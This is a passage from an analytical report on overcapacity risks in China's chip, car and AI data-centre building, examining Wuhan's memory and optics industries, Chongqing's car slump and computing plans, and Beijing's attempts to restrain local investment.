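Demand for cars is also mixed. China's car exports rose 37.6 percent by value in October from a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增长137.1%* (2026), but domestic retail sales fell sharply in November. Data centres could become a second large market for silicon carbide, because new high-voltage power systems for AI servers can use it. However, they would have to buy a lot of it to make up for a long slump in electric car sales.

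Of the four markets, the overcapacity warning is strongest for silicon carbide. Shortages of equipment and memory limit AI chip production, and foundries can choose among many products, but silicon carbide plants depend heavily on one industry that is in a price war. Cities may also turn to newer materials before their current plants have recovered their costs. People's Daily reported that, under the 2026 electronics plan, China will begin to industrialise power chips made from gallium oxide and diamond.

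### Rules that require domestic chips

Some demand for Chinese AI chips exists because rules stop buyers from choosing foreign ones. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Shanghai first tried a rule requiring data centres to buy half their chips from domestic suppliers, and Beijing later extended it nationwide. A November 2025 ban went further by excluding foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

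The NDRC is drafting a plan for a national computing network that would require at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, to come from domestic suppliers. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them by 2028. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that government debt would provide much of the money. The budget of 2 trillion yuan over five years averages about $59 billion a year, nearly as much as the Chinese AI chip market is expected to be worth in 2030. Much of the budget would go to buildings, power and other equipment, but public buyers could still decide how well many chip companies do.

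Trivium China describes the result as a protected market for domestic companies that can approach foreign performance. It also notes that the November rule was unpublished guidance, so Beijing could quietly relax it. A city that builds a chip plant to serve this market therefore relies on a policy that could change long before the plant pays for itself.

Some of this demand is real, because American export controls would push many buyers towards Chinese chips anyway. In May 2026 the United States clarified that advanced AI chips need an export licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese, wherever the buyer is, People's Daily reported. A Chinese company that can't get an Nvidia chip may be willing to pay full price for a Huawei one.

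Other buyers seem to prefer foreign chips when they can get them. The authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei hardware, but the company eventually went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips are better at running finished models than at training new ones. At an industry event in March 2026, an executive at a Chongqing foundry said China was five to ten years behind in data centre and car chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* (2026).

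Suppose a data centre owner has to replace the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators with domestic chips that do the same work. The owner needs more chips, so the yearly fixed cost rises from 40 million yuan to 46 million, and the running cost from 2 yuan an hour to 3.

| Rental price per hour (yuan) | Break-even with foreign chips | Break-even with domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 75% |
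| 7 | 91% | 131% |

The domestic cluster can make money at 10 yuan an hour if it finds enough customers, but at 7 yuan it loses money even when full. If the city paid the extra running cost, the break-even utilization rate at 7 yuan would fall, but only to 105 percent. Meanwhile, the chipmaker has sold its chips at full price and reports a healthy profit.

Domestic-chip rules can therefore keep chip plants busy while making overcapacity more likely in data centres. High rents often cover the extra cost, which makes much of this demand viable for now. If rents fell, customers with a choice would look for cheaper computing, and governments would have to cover more of the losses or let data centres fail.

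Supporters of protection can argue that early orders help Chinese chipmakers improve. If so, protection should become less necessary over time. Private companies would buy Chinese chips without being told to, and the cost gap with foreign chips for the same work would shrink. If public projects were still the main buyers in 2030, the policy would have secured supply without creating a competitive industry.

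### Is the duplication deliberate?

Duchâtel argues that Chinese overcapacity is "intentional inefficiency", which outsiders mistake for a weakness. On this view, Beijing lets chip clusters in cities such as Hefei, Wuxi and Wuhan duplicate one another for a while. Competition improves the best companies, and the government then weeds out the weak ones and concentrates money on the winners.

Some evidence supports the second step. The third phase of the Big Fund, the central government's chip investment fund, relies much less on local governments and concentrates on a few large companies, including SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip and Yangtze Memory. Beijing also plans to merge hundreds of chip equipment and materials suppliers into about a dozen main ones.

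It is much less clear that Beijing planned the first step. In the same collection, Chang describes overcapacity as a by-product of local incentives that the central government does not necessarily want. Beijing's guidance for the current plan also told provinces to avoid repetition, which suggests that it did not intend the duplication. The government may have become good at using waste it couldn't prevent.

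The theory is also hard to prove wrong if every survivor counts as a winner and every failure as weeding out. HSMC, the failed Wuhan chip project, could then count as part of a successful strategy, even though it collapsed because it ran out of money. A fair test has to define beforehand what each outcome would look like.

| Evidence | If redundancy works as a strategy | If it is mostly waste |
|---|---|---|
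| Weak plants in a downturn | They close or join stronger companies | Cities keep paying for them |
| Mergers | They cross city lines and end duplication | They combine accounts but keep every plant |
| New projects | Fewer cities start them | Other cities replace those that failed |
| Surviving companies | They sell without special protection | They still depend on required purchases |

Hua Hong's takeover of Shanghai Huali Microelectronics, completed in the third quarter of 2026, is an early case of consolidation. According to 华虹宏力's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the same parent already controlled both companies, so no rival city gave up a chipmaker. Hua Hong's gross margin was 24.6 percent with Huali and 19.9 percent without it, and the company reported operating benefits from the merger. But it is building a third production line in Wuxi, so the merger has not reduced capacity.

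Chang also wrote in 2025 that Hua Hong was merging with SMIC. A year later, the two companies still publish separate results. A merger between them would be a much better test of whether Beijing can combine clusters with different local backers.

The boom has postponed most closures of weak plants. Because SMIC and Hua Hong are running at full capacity, other foundries can win orders they would lose in a normal year, and even a poor plant may look worth keeping. About a third of SMIC's third-quarter profit went to outside shareholders in its subsidiaries, including state and local government funds, and these returns give cities a reason to build more plants.

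The best evidence will come when chip prices fall. Duchâtel's account will look convincing if the third phase of the Big Fund refuses to rescue weak plants and cities let stronger companies take them over. If Hefei, Wuxi and other cities instead lend more money to their own chipmakers and wait for chipmakers elsewhere to close, the chip industry will have repeated the steel industry's pattern of overcapacity.

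## How Wuhan and Chongqing measure up

CNA's March 2026 report named both Wuhan and Chongqing, but the two cities depend on different industries. Wuhan's largest investment is in memory chips, and its memory plants are running at full capacity. Chongqing depends on cars, and it is making fewer of them than a year ago. Both cities are also adding AI computing capacity, but their published figures don't show how much of it customers rent.

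### Wuhan's memory plants

Optics Valley, officially the East Lake High-Tech Development Zone, grew out of Wuhan's work on optical fibre in the 1970s. Local companies made optical modules, which send data as light, but had to import the control chips inside them. According to Huxiu, this is one reason the city moved into chips. The zone now has more than 300 chip companies, with output of more than 120 billion yuan in 2025.

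Yangtze Memory is the most important of them. It used 94.42 percent of its capacity in 2023 and 98.02 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026). Although utilization was high in both periods, the company lost 19.2 billion yuan on revenue of 18.7 billion in 2023 and made a profit of 33.4 billion on revenue of 47 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

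Most of that change came from prices. The average price of its flash memory was 173 percent higher in early 2026 than in 2025, while the cost of making it fell by 9 percent, as 雅萱 (2026) reported in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火”*. If prices returned to their 2025 average, and volumes and costs stayed the same, the quarter's gross profit on flash memory would drop from about 36 billion yuan to 7 billion. Yangtze Memory could withstand that drop, but a repeat of 2023, when its gross margin on flash memory was 1 percent, would be much harder to withstand.

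The 2023 slump also supports the warning's fourth premise, that surplus capacity is slow to close. Samsung, Micron and other rivals cut production that year, while Yangtze Memory kept its plants busy and had to write down its inventory by 11.4 billion yuan. That choice worked out for the company, which at its early 2026 rate of profit would earn back the whole 2023 loss in less than two months.

Four state-backed shareholders, funded by Hubei province, Wuhan, the Optics Valley authorities and the national Big Fund, hold about 75 percent of Yangtze Memory, according to 张雅琦 (2026), in *长江存储科创板IPO已受理*. In 2022, a Hubei state investment company paid 5.1 billion yuan for the stake held by Tsinghua Unigroup, a heavily indebted technology group, partly to keep it from investors in another province. From 2023 to March 2026, Yangtze Memory spent 96.4 billion yuan on plant and other long-term assets.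 Its profits over the same period, net of the 2023 loss, were about 35 billion yuan.

Yangtze Memory has real customers, but few of them are abroad. Its five largest customers provided 54 percent of its revenue in early 2026, and Caijing magazine's *长存控股闯关IPO* (2026) describes its business as concentrated among leading Chinese companies. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in late 2022, which makes foreign customers harder to win. It ranked third in the world by shipments in the second quarter but only fifth by revenue, because it sells mainly to makers of consumer devices.

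The company plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan of the 33 billion yuan from its share sale on upgrading existing production lines and the rest on research, all at its present site. That is less risky than building a new plant without customers, but the denser chips from the upgraded lines will still add to the supply of memory. A former head of Samsung's chip division expects memory prices to start falling in the second half of 2027, or the first half of 2028 at the latest, partly because Chinese companies are expanding quickly.

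### Other plants in Optics Valley

Optical components are the Wuhan products most likely to have large export orders. Data centres worldwide need them, and local companies such as Yangtze Optical Fibre and Cable (YOFC) and Accelink sell abroad. But the zone's headline figures are for output, not orders, so we can't tell how much of its optical capacity foreign customers have booked.

YOFC also opened a silicon carbide plant in Optics Valley in 2025. It can make 360,000 wafers a year, enough for about 1.44 million electric and hybrid cars, according to Liu (2025), in *Optics Valley emerging as nation's high-tech hub*. These figures measure capacity, and a utilisation rate or a list of signed customers would be far more useful for judging overcapacity. The plant could not switch to memory chips if car orders fell short.

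Wuhan's digital economy totals don't separate these businesses. The city's core digital industries invoiced 458.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 30.1 percent, or about 106 billion yuan, from a year earlier, according to Hubei Daily's *武汉抢滩智能体商业化元年* (2026). Yangtze Memory's revenue in the first quarter alone was 31 billion yuan above its quarterly average for 2025. If its invoices count towards the city's total, the memory boom accounts for at least 30 percent of the growth, and probably much more once the second quarter is included. The total is therefore weak evidence that Wuhan's AI businesses are doing well.

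### Wuhan's computing and AI targets

In July 2026, Wuhan had eight AI computing centres and one supercomputing centre, with a combined capacity of 6,656 petaflops. The city had about 0.3 percent of China's AI computing capacity and 1 percent of the country's population. Two companies, Kingsoft and Paratera, are building computing capacity in Yichang, a city further up the Yangtze, and Hubei Daily expected this to give Wuhan another 3,000 to 4,000 petaflops by the end of the year.

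Wuhan aims to have more than 15,000 petaflops of computing power by 2028. This is equivalent to only about 15,000 Nvidia H100s, although GMT8 Press' *Wuhan initiates construction of a super large-scale AI city* (2026) makes it seem enormous by comparing it to 7.5 million high-performance computers. The county of Jiashan already has that much computing power in the first phase of one data centre.

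By size alone, Wuhan does not look overbuilt. Viable demand is harder to judge, because in July the city was about to introduce 100 million yuan of computing vouchers. If it spent all of that in a year, and the vouchers covered half of a price of 7 yuan per accelerator-hour, the money would subsidise about 3,300 accelerators, or about half of Wuhan's current capacity measured in H100s. Full data centres would therefore not be strong evidence of viable demand.

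Most of the city's other AI targets count products. At a February 2026 conference where officials discussed an action plan for 2026 to 2028, Wuhan announced that it would create 225 AI agents in three years for industry, services, education, culture and tourism, healthcare and urban renewal (China Services Info, *Wuhan aims to become leading city in digital intelligent economy*, 2026). By July it counted more than 1,200 agents in use. The two counts probably use different definitions, and neither measures what anyone paid for the agents. Optics Valley has its own target of 1,000 agent products and 100 influential agent companies. It plans to spend more than 1 billion yuan over three years, or roughly 1 million yuan per product.

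The city also has a task list for building datasets, *武汉市2026年高质量数据集建设任务专项清单* (2026). For the car industry, the task is to combine driving routes, factory records, driver behaviour and charging data for uses such as testing self-driving software. For optical electronics, it is to collect test results and images of defects. The list gives each task's name, setting and content but no buyers.

Longer-term documents are more ambitious about industry. The Wuhan Communist Party committee's proposal for the city's five-year plan, reported by Zhitongcaijing, calls for Wuhan to become a "world storage capital", meaning a centre for memory. The Hubei outline, published by Hubei Daily (2026), includes plans to make the province central China's hub in the national computing network, with target delays of 1 millisecond within a city and 3 milliseconds between cities. These targets are more sensible than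 a petaflop target for a province worried about idle computing, because faster connections would help put existing machines to use.

Landing Med, an Optics Valley company that uses AI to screen for cervical cancer, is one example of demand from paying customers. In March 2026 a hospital in Dongxihu, the district that backed HSMC, ordered tests on 30 samples. The company charged by the token, and the tests used 36 million tokens. Its chairwoman, Sun Xiaorong, estimates that screening 300 million samples a year across China would be worth 7.2 billion yuan, or 24 yuan per sample. At 1.2 million tokens per sample, that is 20 yuan per million tokens, well above the average price in China.

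But Landing's work needs very little computing. Its tests in Wuhan have used 1.6 trillion tokens over several years, while China processes more than 500 trillion a day. A city can therefore have useful AI companies that use little of its data centre capacity. Much of Landing's business in Hubei also comes from a three-year, province-wide screening programme, and such programmes usually depend on public money.

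### Chongqing's falling car output

Chongqing made 1.87 million cars in the first ten months of 2026, 15 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Auto Hub Chongqing Turns to AI to Boost Industry Growth*. National output fell 4.1 percent. The city's output of electric and hybrid cars rose 3 percent, compared with 13 percent nationwide.

Chongqing's two best-known carmakers did worse than the city as a whole. Changan's output fell 17 percent to 1.83 million, and output at Seres, which makes electric and hybrid cars with Huawei, fell 24 percent to 307,200. Their combined output is more than the city's total because the companies also have factories elsewhere, so we can't use these figures to judge how busy any one Chongqing factory is.

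Feng Lei, a researcher at the consultancy Firestone, told Yicai Global that Chongqing is closing petrol-car capacity faster than it is opening electric capacity. Feng expects the pressure to last one or two years and regards it as a period of restructuring, not a long decline. If Feng is right, the city is getting rid of old capacity, which is evidence against the fourth premise. But closing petrol-car factories can't explain why Seres is making fewer cars. A shortage of buyers is a more likely reason, although Feng expects Seres's new models to help.

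Chongqing wants to make 3.8 million cars a year by 2030, including 2.5 million electric and hybrid ones. At this year's pace it will make about 2.2 million in 2026, so output would have to grow by about 14 percent a year. Officials also want to double exports to 1.2 million. Even if they succeed, the city would have to sell nearly a million more cars a year in China than it does now, where carmakers are already in a price war.

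The target matches a hope of producing more than 10 percent of national output and, as far as the published figures show, was not based on orders. Some of the new capacity could replace old capacity, and factories can switch from petrol to electric cars at a cost. But if Chongqing builds capacity for 3.8 million cars and sells 2.5 million, it will use only about two thirds of that capacity. Other car-making cities will have little reason to give up their share.

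### The STMicroelectronics and San'an plant

Chongqing's biggest chip project makes silicon carbide chips for the same industry. In June 2023 the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics and the Chinese company San'an announced a joint plant in the city, which they expected to cost about $3.2 billion by its completion in 2028. The two companies would fund it with their own money, loans and local government support. San'an would build a separate factory beside it to supply the silicon carbide discs.

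The plant has a clearer buyer than most local projects because it makes chips only for STMicroelectronics, which sells them to customers in China. STMicroelectronics has its own money at stake and decades of experience in power chips, so it is a much more convincing partner than Bao Enbao was for HSMC. However, it still has to find the final buyers, and it committed to the plant before silicon carbide prices fell sharply. The partners don't report a utilisation rate, so it is unclear how much of the plant's capacity is in use in late 2026.

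Chongqing's carmakers are a potential market for local chips. In 2025 Ding Yao, a director at a government think tank in the city, told The Straits Times that the carmakers still relied on imported chips and precise sensors, in an article that The Star republished as *Big dreams, shiny projects and regional inequalities in China’s inland cities*. Ding estimated that the local supply chain was only about 45 percent complete. Local chips could replace some of those imports even if the city's car production did not grow, but this would take sales from suppliers elsewhere without increasing total sales.

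### Chongqing's computing plan

Chongqing's computing plan is much larger than Wuhan's. The city had 30,000 petaflops of "dispatchable" AI computing in 2025, meaning capacity it can schedule for users, and aims to reach 150,000 by 2030, according to the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

Chongqing's planned fivefold increase in computing capacity is slower than the growth planned for the whole country. If both targets are met, the city's share of national capacity will drop from about 1.9 percent to 1.5 percent. Chongqing may not have to build all of the planned capacity, because the target could include machines in Xinjiang that its users can reach. The city is developing a computing base there and a faster connection to Hami, a city in Xinjiang.

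The cost also looks manageable if Chongqing's AI industry grows as planned. At the hypothetical 1,000-accelerator cluster's cost per petaflop, running 150,000 petaflops at full use would cost about 8.6 billion yuan a year, including fixed costs. That is about 3.5 percent of the 250 billion yuan that the city wants its core AI industries to reach by 2030. Local companies could plausibly spend that much on computing, although they might spend it in Beijing or Chengdu instead.

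The plan is less reassuring about how the city will tell if it has overbuilt. Its 13 indicators include the number of AI companies (to rise from 392 to 1,000) and datasets (from 85 to 5,000), but none measures how much of the city's computing capacity customers use. The only two binding indicators concern the safety of data and AI-generated content. Officials also intend to build infrastructure "moderately ahead" of need. Their table gives no 2025 figures for the use of AI devices and agents or for the size of the core industry.

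Chongqing has set faster adoption targets than the central government. Its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), calls for more than 70 percent of users to have new AI devices and agents by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027, compared with a national target of 70 percent for 2027. Without a starting figure, nobody outside the government can check whether the city is on course.

To attract customers, Chongqing will offer more computing vouchers and may add vouchers for storage, data transmission and tokens. It also wants banks to accept algorithms, intellectual property and rights to use data as loan collateral. This could help young companies that own little else. But an algorithm may be worth very little after the company behind it fails, so banks would lose the most when many AI companies were in trouble.

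Chongqing shares its national computing hub with Chengdu, about 300 kilometres away. Yang reported that Chengdu had more than 1,000 AI-related companies at the end of 2025 and stronger research universities. Chongqing, according to Yang, had 211 smart factories and many places to use AI. Deng Lanyan, vice president of a Chongqing research institute, thinks the two cities should divide the work, with Chengdu providing more of the technology and Chongqing more of the uses. That division makes sense, but the companies most likely to rent large numbers of accelerators are in Chengdu, which has its own national-level computing centre. The shared hub will reduce overcapacity only if each city sends customers to the other instead of building more capacity for them.

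The two cities plan to monitor and schedule their computing together, and Chongqing wants to partner with other cities and sell computing abroad. Older centres can be upgraded into AI centres. Chongqing would therefore have more options for using or selling surplus computing than an isolated county would, provided the chips were good enough.

### Does AI in cars create new demand?

Chongqing is responding to its car slump by putting AI into cars. Wang Zhijie, head of the city's economy and information technology commission, told a press conference in October 2026 that this would be a key source of growth until 2030. Changan already has approval for a car that can drive itself under some conditions, and driver-assistance systems from Qianli Technology are in more than a million cars. The city will also expand robotaxis and driverless delivery vehicles.

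Better software could persuade some people to buy a new car sooner or pay more for it. Chongqing's officials want a quarter of the city's output to be cars priced above 200,000 yuan, which would be 950,000 cars in 2030. But carmakers across China are adding similar features, so buyers may get much of the benefit, and Chongqing may have to invest in AI just to keep its existing customers. Robotaxis could also reduce car sales, since one robotaxi running all day can replace many trips in private cars.

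AI in cars creates clearer demand for computing because companies need many accelerators to train driving software. This would help fill Chongqing's data centres but also tie them to the car industry. Suppose a long car slump and a shortage of data-centre customers each have a one in three chance of happening. The chance that the city faces both is one in nine if the risks are unrelated, but closer to one in three if carmakers are the data centres' main customers.

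For now, AI looks more like a further investment in the car industry than a new source of demand. It may still be the right investment, because a car city that ignored driver assistance would probably lose buyers even faster. The best evidence of new demand would be drivers paying extra for the software year after year and carmakers renting local computing without vouchers.

### Where the two cities overlap

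The warning's second premise, that cities build much the same things, fits some of Wuhan's and Chongqing's projects much better than others.

| Field | Wuhan | Chongqing | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | Yangtze Memory | No comparable plant | No |
| Silicon carbide chips | YOFC | STMicroelectronics and San'an | Yes, for carmakers across China |
| AI computing | 15,000 petaflops by 2028 | 150,000 petaflops by 2030 | Partly, for work that can move |
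| Driverless vehicles | A large robotaxi fleet | Robotaxis and delivery vehicles | Yes, in technology; no, in local rides |
| Light-based (photonic) chips | Decades of experience in optics | A priority in the AI plan | Possibly later |
| One-person AI companies | Subsidies of up to 5 million yuan | Cheap rent and shared offices | Yes, for founders |

Both cities hope that AI will let one person run a company. Wuhan subsidises such companies under rules it issued in February 2026, which GMT8 Press' *Wuhan* (2026) summarised, and Chongqing's plan includes similar support. These programmes cost little compared with chip plants, and a founder who moves from one city to the other leaves few assets behind.

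Duplication within Chongqing may matter more. Its AI plan encourages 14 districts and development zones to build robot industries and 12 to build smart-car industries. Chongqing is about the size of Austria, so some spread is reasonable, and districts could specialise in different parts of each industry. But if each one tries to build a complete industry, the city will repeat on a smaller scale the competition that Beijing is trying to discourage between provinces.

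Silicon carbide is the most expensive overlap between the two cities. By Liu's figures, each 6-inch wafer from YOFC's plant can supply four cars. The Chongqing plant has a planned capacity of 480,000 wafers a year. Its wafers are 8 inches across and have about 78 percent more area, so at the same rate the plant could supply about 3.4 million cars. Together, the two plants could equip more than 4.8 million cars a year, almost twice the number of electric and hybrid cars Chongqing hopes to make in 2030. China makes well over 10 million such cars a year, enough in principle to absorb this output, but many cheaper models use ordinary silicon chips, and plants in other cities compete for the same customers.

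## Beijing's attempts to restrain local building

Neither Wuhan nor Chongqing gains by leaving a market to the other, so only the central government can limit how much they build in total. It overruled local governments on steel and coal in 2016, but in AI it has mostly asked cities for restraint while also asking them for growth.

### Warnings with an exception

In July 2025, at a conference on urban policy, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The next month, three days after the government published the details of AI Plus, NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach", Fortune reported. Zhang wanted provinces to build on their own strengths and existing industries. But at the same briefing, according to Nurmamat, the NDRC promised more computing vouchers and trial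 subsidies for consumers who buy AI products. A city could also follow Zhang's guidance and still build a data centre, since almost any city can name a local industry that AI would help.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)'s *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), which the legislature received in March, admits to a "glaring imbalance between strong supply and weak demand" in the economy. For key industries, the NDRC promises monitoring, early warnings, evaluation of new projects and better ways for surplus plants to close. But in emerging industries, it will "allow appropriate surplus capacity" to encourage competition and innovation. The report counts AI among these industries and doesn't explain how much surplus is appropriate.

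This is some of the best evidence for Duchâtel's view that Beijing deliberately tolerates duplication. A local official could reasonably conclude that the rules for steel don't apply to AI, though the evidence doesn't show that Beijing planned the duplication.

The government also needs investment projects to support growth. The same report says that infrastructure investment is shrinking and manufacturing investment is growing more slowly, while the economic growth target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 percent. In April, the Politburo put computing among six "networks" for priority investment, alongside water, power grids, communications, urban pipes and logistics. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) says the six are meant to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. If data centres are partly a way to keep the economy growing, Beijing may not want to slow their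 construction.

### Approval and location

A large data centre needs land, a power connection and an energy review, and officials can stop a project at any of these stages. The NDRC revised the energy review in 2025 and now also assesses new projects' carbon emissions. Officials should also scrutinise proposals more closely from areas where rack use is below MIIT's 50 percent threshold.

These checks are useful, but an efficient data centre with no customers could pass the energy review. Zhu Keli, who founded a Chinese economic research institute, told the state broadcaster CCTV that building computing capacity shouldn't be a contest over the number of racks. Zhu wants rules on which projects may go ahead, and capital directed towards real business needs (*国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？*, 2026).

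One such rule could require signed leases before construction. In the earlier example, ten cities each plan a cluster in a market that can fill five. If each city had to lease 40 percent in advance, all ten could qualify, because together they would need only four clusters' worth of customers. A 60 percent requirement would allow at most eight, and all eight could make a small profit at 10 yuan an hour. The threshold therefore has to be above the break-even rate to do much good. Approvers would also have to exclude leases to the city's own agencies and companies, or cities could meet the requirement without any outside customers.

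Siting rules steer large projects towards places with suitable power and network connections, but they don't limit how much is built overall. In Qingyang, part of the official hub in Gansu, builders are working on the first phase of a computing centre that could provide 108,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). That is 3.6 times what all of Chongqing had in 2025. Qingyang may well find enough customers, but its location doesn't guarantee that it will.

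### Limits on subsidies, funds and debt

Since August 2024, regulations have required Chinese officials to review new policies for their effect on competition before issuing them. A city generally may not give selected firms tax breaks or subsidies without a basis in law or approval from the State Council. A voucher that a start-up could spend at any data centre should pass this review more easily than one limited to the city's own.

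The review has two weaknesses as a remedy for overcapacity. It allows exceptions for policies that promote technological progress, and a city can easily claim that an AI project qualifies. It also tests whether a subsidy treats firms equally, not whether it is too large. A city that offers cheap power to every data centre may pass the review and still attract far too many of them.

In its March report, the NDRC promised a list of what local governments may and may not do to attract investment, and said it would control tax breaks and subsidies. A list would be easier to enforce than a general principle, because a firm or a rival city could point to the rule that an offer breaks.

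Beijing limited guidance funds in January 2025. The State Council's General Office told governments not to set up investment funds to attract firms, and told counties to strictly control new funds. The restrictions make sense because if ten cities use public money to compete for one factory, the country still gets only one factory, and the winner may have paid too much for it.

Purpose is hard to prove, however. Dongguan announced its 20 billion yuan group of funds a year and a half later, and it can describe the factories it hopes to attract as industrial development, perhaps correctly. The central government is meanwhile expanding its own role, and has launched a national venture capital fund with three regional funds covering the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. This moves some investment decisions away from cities. Central funds won't necessarily choose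 better, though, since Luo and colleagues found that central industrial policies fitted local supply chains less well than local ones did.

Limits on borrowing may matter more than either rule. The NDRC reports that more than 82 percent of local financing vehicles had "ended operations" by the end of 2025 and that their outstanding debts had fallen by more than 74 percent. If cities have lost these companies as a source of loans, they will find it much harder to build without private partners. But a vehicle can give up its official status and carry on as an ordinary city-owned company. Local governments can also issue 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds in 2026, though the bonds may not fund projects on a prohibited list.

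### Monitoring what is in use

Officials need to know which data centres are idle before they can refuse to approve similar ones. In September 2026, the organisers of a national computing conference announced that China had achieved unified monitoring of its computing resources. According to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), the monitoring platform is a response to scattered sites, unclear inventories and weak coordination between regions.

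The monitoring covered only about 70 percent of AI computing in July. The headline of People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) gives a figure of more than 60 percent for computing in September, which probably includes ordinary servers. The unmonitored capacity could change the national rental rate a lot. If customers had rented 70 percent of the monitored capacity but only 20 percent of the remaining 30 percent, the national rate would be 55 percent.

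He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, thinks policy has moved beyond construction to whether computing can be found, scheduled and used by businesses. That change is sensible, provided officials collect the right numbers. They would learn much more from the share of accelerators rented to outside customers, and the price those customers pay, than from rack use. With those figures, they could reject a new centre in a city whose existing one was half empty, unless the new one offered something customers couldn't already get.

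### What a national network can fix

On the national computing network, operators list their spare capacity, customers describe what they need, and scheduling software sends each job to a suitable site. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports more than 70 transmission corridors between major hubs and regions, and a national marketplace with over 2,000 computing products and 10,000 business users. Economic Information Daily describes these as registered users, some of whom may never have bought anything, so sales would be a better measure of success.

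Some claims for the network are very optimistic. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that moving work between centres and away from busy hours had raised use across a supercomputing network from under 50 percent to full capacity. Sugon has an interest in the project, and Cao did not explain how it measured use. In June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said more cautiously that the technology and arrangements for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs, according to China.org.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

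The network can help most during off-peak hours and at remote sites. Li said that by the end of 2025, the network delay between any two of the eight national hubs, and from any province to a hub, was below 20 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a chatbot. A company could also run overnight work on machines in Gansu that would otherwise be idle.

Moving data can take much longer than the network delay suggests. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes more than nine days. At 100 gigabits per second it takes about 22 hours, which may be acceptable for a training job that runs for weeks. The network therefore needs high capacity as well as low delay, and customers need affordable access to it.

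Small clusters are much harder to combine. Suppose two sites train one model with 100 billion parameters and have to exchange two bytes per parameter after every step. That is 200 gigabytes, which takes four seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. If the calculation also takes four seconds, the accelerators spend half their time waiting. Researchers have found ways to exchange data less often, but most customers would still prefer a single large cluster.

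The network also can't help much where the chips, the building or the software don't suit the job.

Even successful matching doesn't always make a data centre profitable. The hypothetical cluster loses 12 million yuan a year if it is 40 percent full at 10 yuan an hour. If the network fills another 20 percent at 6 yuan an hour, the annual loss falls to about 5 million yuan, and the country gets more work from chips it has already bought.

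The network could also make price wars worse. One of Bai Chong'en's conditions for a price war is that customers can switch easily, and a national marketplace lets them do so. A half-empty centre in one province could offer its spare hours to customers everywhere, and other owners would have to respond. Customers would benefit, and some bad centres would close sooner if their cities stopped covering the losses.

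### The 2 trillion yuan plan

Beijing is also considering its own plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years building data centres, run mostly by state telecom firms. The plan was still in early discussions in June, when Reuters (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report on it, and the details could change.

Official statements since then have left its status unclear. On 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mostly from enterprises. Xinhua's account of the briefing doesn't mention the 2 trillion yuan plan. On 11 September, the State Council discussed the network and called for a rational layout, orderly construction and a better match between supply and demand. Xinhua's *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2026) gives no budget.

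The two sums probably overlap. Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) reports that the 2 trillion yuan excludes private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, whereas Jiang expected the 4 trillion to include a lot of private investment. The cost of hardware also suggests an overlap. China needs the equivalent of another 7.2 million Nvidia H100s to reach its 2030 target for AI computing. In June, a server with eight H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s, cost 3.8 million yuan. At that price, the servers would cost about 3.4 trillion yuan, before buildings and power. Adding 2 trillion to Jiang's figure would pay for far more than the target requires, although Chinese chips may cost more or less for the same speed.

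This leaves little for cities. Alibaba and Tencent spent about 120 billion yuan in the second quarter, at least 80 percent of it on AI. At that rate, their AI spending over five years would total at least 1.9 trillion yuan. Together with the state plan, that would use up nearly all of the 4 trillion, without counting ByteDance, Baidu or any local project. The comparison is rough because some of the platforms' spending is abroad. But either the planners expect national projects to replace much of the local building, or total investment will be well above 4 trillion.

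The difference matters a great deal for overcapacity. Suppose cities would build 100 clusters on their own, customers could fill 120, and the state firms add 60.

| Local clusters dropped for each state cluster | Total clusters | Average share rented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 75% |
| One for every two | 130 | 92% |
| One for one | 100 | 100%, with some customers unserved |

At 7 yuan an hour, the hypothetical cluster breaks even at 91 percent. The state programme would therefore cause widespread losses if cities kept building as before, but almost none if they dropped one project for every two that the state firms built.

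Cities may be willing to make this trade when a state firm builds locally. The project adds to the city's investment figures regardless of who owns it, and the city risks less of its own money. A city that the state firms pass over gets nothing in return, and its leader still wants a project to show. To restrain that city, Beijing would have to reject its plans as well as have state firms build elsewhere.

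State telecom firms would bring national networks and many large customers. They could shift computing work between their own sites without negotiating with another owner. But some of the vacant capacity is in their older data halls, and a national company can misjudge demand on a larger scale than a city can.

### Have the warnings changed anything?

Many critics expect local officials to keep building despite Beijing's warnings, because growth targets matter more to their careers. The totals for 2026 mostly support this. Publicly tendered data centre contracts worth at least 100 million yuan rose by more than 18 percent in both number and value in the first seven months, according to an incomplete count in 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026). China also added more AI computing in the third quarter than in either of the first two.

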